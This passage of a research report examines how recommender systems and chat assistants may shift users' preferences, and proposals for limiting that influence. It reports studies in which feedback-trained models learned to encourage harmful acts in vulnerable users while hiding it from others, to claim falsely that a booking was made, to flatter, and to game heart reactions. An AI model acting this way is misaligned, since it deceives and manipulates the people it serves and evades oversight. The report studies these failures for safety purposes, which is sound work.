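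Compromise doesn't avoid the choice either. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves together. The 2022 recommender simulations did something similar, giving three sets of preferences equal weight. If doing nothing is worth zero to both versions of Bob and the original Bob's preferences get 60 percent of the weight, each showing is worth 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, so the system does nothing. If they get 40 percent, each showing is worth +20, and the system converts him. An engineer using this method would need estimates of both the prior and the induced preference, and would still have to choose the weights.

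### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration that real training methods can produce models that act on the incentive in Bob's example. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so the model learned to encourage them. When only 2 percent of users gave such ratings, it learned to recognize those users from cues in the conversation and behaved well with everyone else.

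The obvious safeguards only partly worked. In another setting, a booking tool failed and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the trained model began talking users out of their trips instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

These experiments all used simulated users, whose ratings followed the researchers' instructions. They show that a model can learn to exploit feedback, and in some cases to steer what users do, but they didn't test whether anyone's preferences changed.

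In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a test on real users of Meta's assistant. They trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart emoji, then gave its score either a small or a larger weight in training the assistant. With the small weight, heart reactions rose by 9.7 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent. With the larger weight, heart reactions rose by 28 percent, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, and the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The model also learned to say "bye" more, because users often leave a heart when a conversation ends. The share of messages containing the word rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent.

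The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where lasting influence would be most worrying. But the study measured only reactions, and people can react to a cheerful message with a heart even if their preferences haven't changed.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Distortion of beliefs was the most common kind, but severe cases of it made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers did not reliably give such responses lower scores.

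Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which the assistant had distorted users' value judgments, which are closest to the subject here. Their method was unlikely to find one, because it required users to recognize the harm within the same conversation. They did find about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and the users often regretted it immediately.

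Newer evidence is mixed on whether training with human preferences explains all agreeable behavior in chat assistants. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three datasets of human comparisons by how much they agreed with the user. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest when agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

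*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and echo their views. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. An engineer who finds that an assistant flatters users therefore can't conclude that human feedback taught it to. However, these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the study did not examine continued training on live reactions, the practice that Williams and colleagues warned about.

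Information about the user may matter more than the training labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. An assistant that remembers its users always has such information.

None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether they came to want something different. The month-long companion trial described earlier comes closer, but its researchers set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so it doesn't show that training on feedback would produce the same effect.

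### Preferences about changing

People have preferences about how their own preferences change. The dinner user might be glad to develop a taste for salad but horrified to develop one for ordering delivery every night. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly, because its reward functions score actions and states but not changes from one reward function to another.

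Kanwal and Tran center their proposal for constructive alignment on what they call meta-preferences. The system may still try to improve people's well-being, but only within limits on how it changes them. One limit, reflective endorsement, allows a policy only if the person, looking back at the end, would not strongly prefer a readily available alternative. This test has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once converted, looks back with satisfaction.

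Asking for approval in advance avoids that problem, but the child would have refused the violin lessons. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform people in ways they can't judge beforehand. A system could require approval both before and after, which would rule out Bob's conversion but also the child's lessons.

To apply such a rule, a tester would need a record, made before the push, of which changes the user would welcome. The tester would also need a randomized comparison showing that the change that occurred was one of them. The same comparison would have to provide evidence that the push did not change the user's meta-preference, because a user who comes to like A may also come to approve of defaults.

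### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran also propose bounded influence, which limits how far a system may move people's preferences, whether or not they approve. It caps the gap at each date between the average preferences the system produces and those a baseline policy would have produced. It also sets a budget for the sum of these gaps over time.

The rule has some odd consequences. The cap limits how far a preference may be from the baseline on any given date, however slowly it got there, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A lasting change counts against the budget again at every date. A monthly gap of 0.2 in the dinner scores would use up a budget of 2 in ten months, and a lifelong love of the violin would eventually exceed any budget. Because the rule compares averages, it might register no influence from a system that pushed half its users toward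 A and half toward B.

The proposal leaves the cap, the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a tutoring system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because the rule would preserve the harm.

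This proposal uses the experiments in this report more directly than the others do. It requires measuring the size of the induced shift against the chosen baseline on several dates, but not finding out whether eating the dishes or merely seeing them caused it. The invented trial with 2,000 users found a difference of 0.32 on the Bradley–Terry scale, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.15 to 0.50. If the group with B as its default is the baseline and the cap is 0.4, the estimate is below the cap but the interval extends above it. A cautious company would require the whole interval to lie below the cap, which gives it a reason to run large trials, since these produce narrower intervals.

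*Long-term Measurements* (2026) recommends using long-run measurements of users in training, as constraints or as part of the reward. This would give systems an incentive to account for slow changes that they now ignore. It would also give them an incentive to influence the measurements, so a company should keep at least one test out of training.

### Sour grapes

Limits on the size of preference changes treat all changes of the same size alike. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster instead distinguishes preferences by how they came about. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The person's wants shrink to fit what is available, through a process they neither choose nor notice. Elster distinguishes this from learning, and from deliberately cultivating a desire, as when an adult takes up the violin hoping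 to come to love it. On this view, satisfying an adaptive preference is weak evidence that someone is well off.

The April default is not a clear case, because the user could always choose B with one tap. A better example would be a user who decided that B had never been any good after the app stopped offering it.

Donald Bruckner replied in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal should decide which ones are. If someone who can no longer run comes to love chess, it would be strange to discount that preference because it began as an adaptation to a loss. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), objects to treating people who accept bad conditions as if they had lost the ability to judge for themselves, when they may be choosing the best option open to them.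 Kanwal and Tran point to the opposite danger. Taking preferences at face value can entrench the inequality that shaped them, as feminist and critical race scholars have stressed.

Elster's account suggests restoring the missing option as a test, which the other proposals don't need. If B returns to the menu and the user's liking for it soon recovers, the dislike probably depended on B being unavailable. If the dislike persists after the user has tried B again, the user may have learned something, though a habit of ordering A could produce the same record. The tester would then need the changed screens and blind tastings described earlier to tell learning from habit. Bruckner's reply also requires telling the user how the preference arose and asking whether they still want to keep it.
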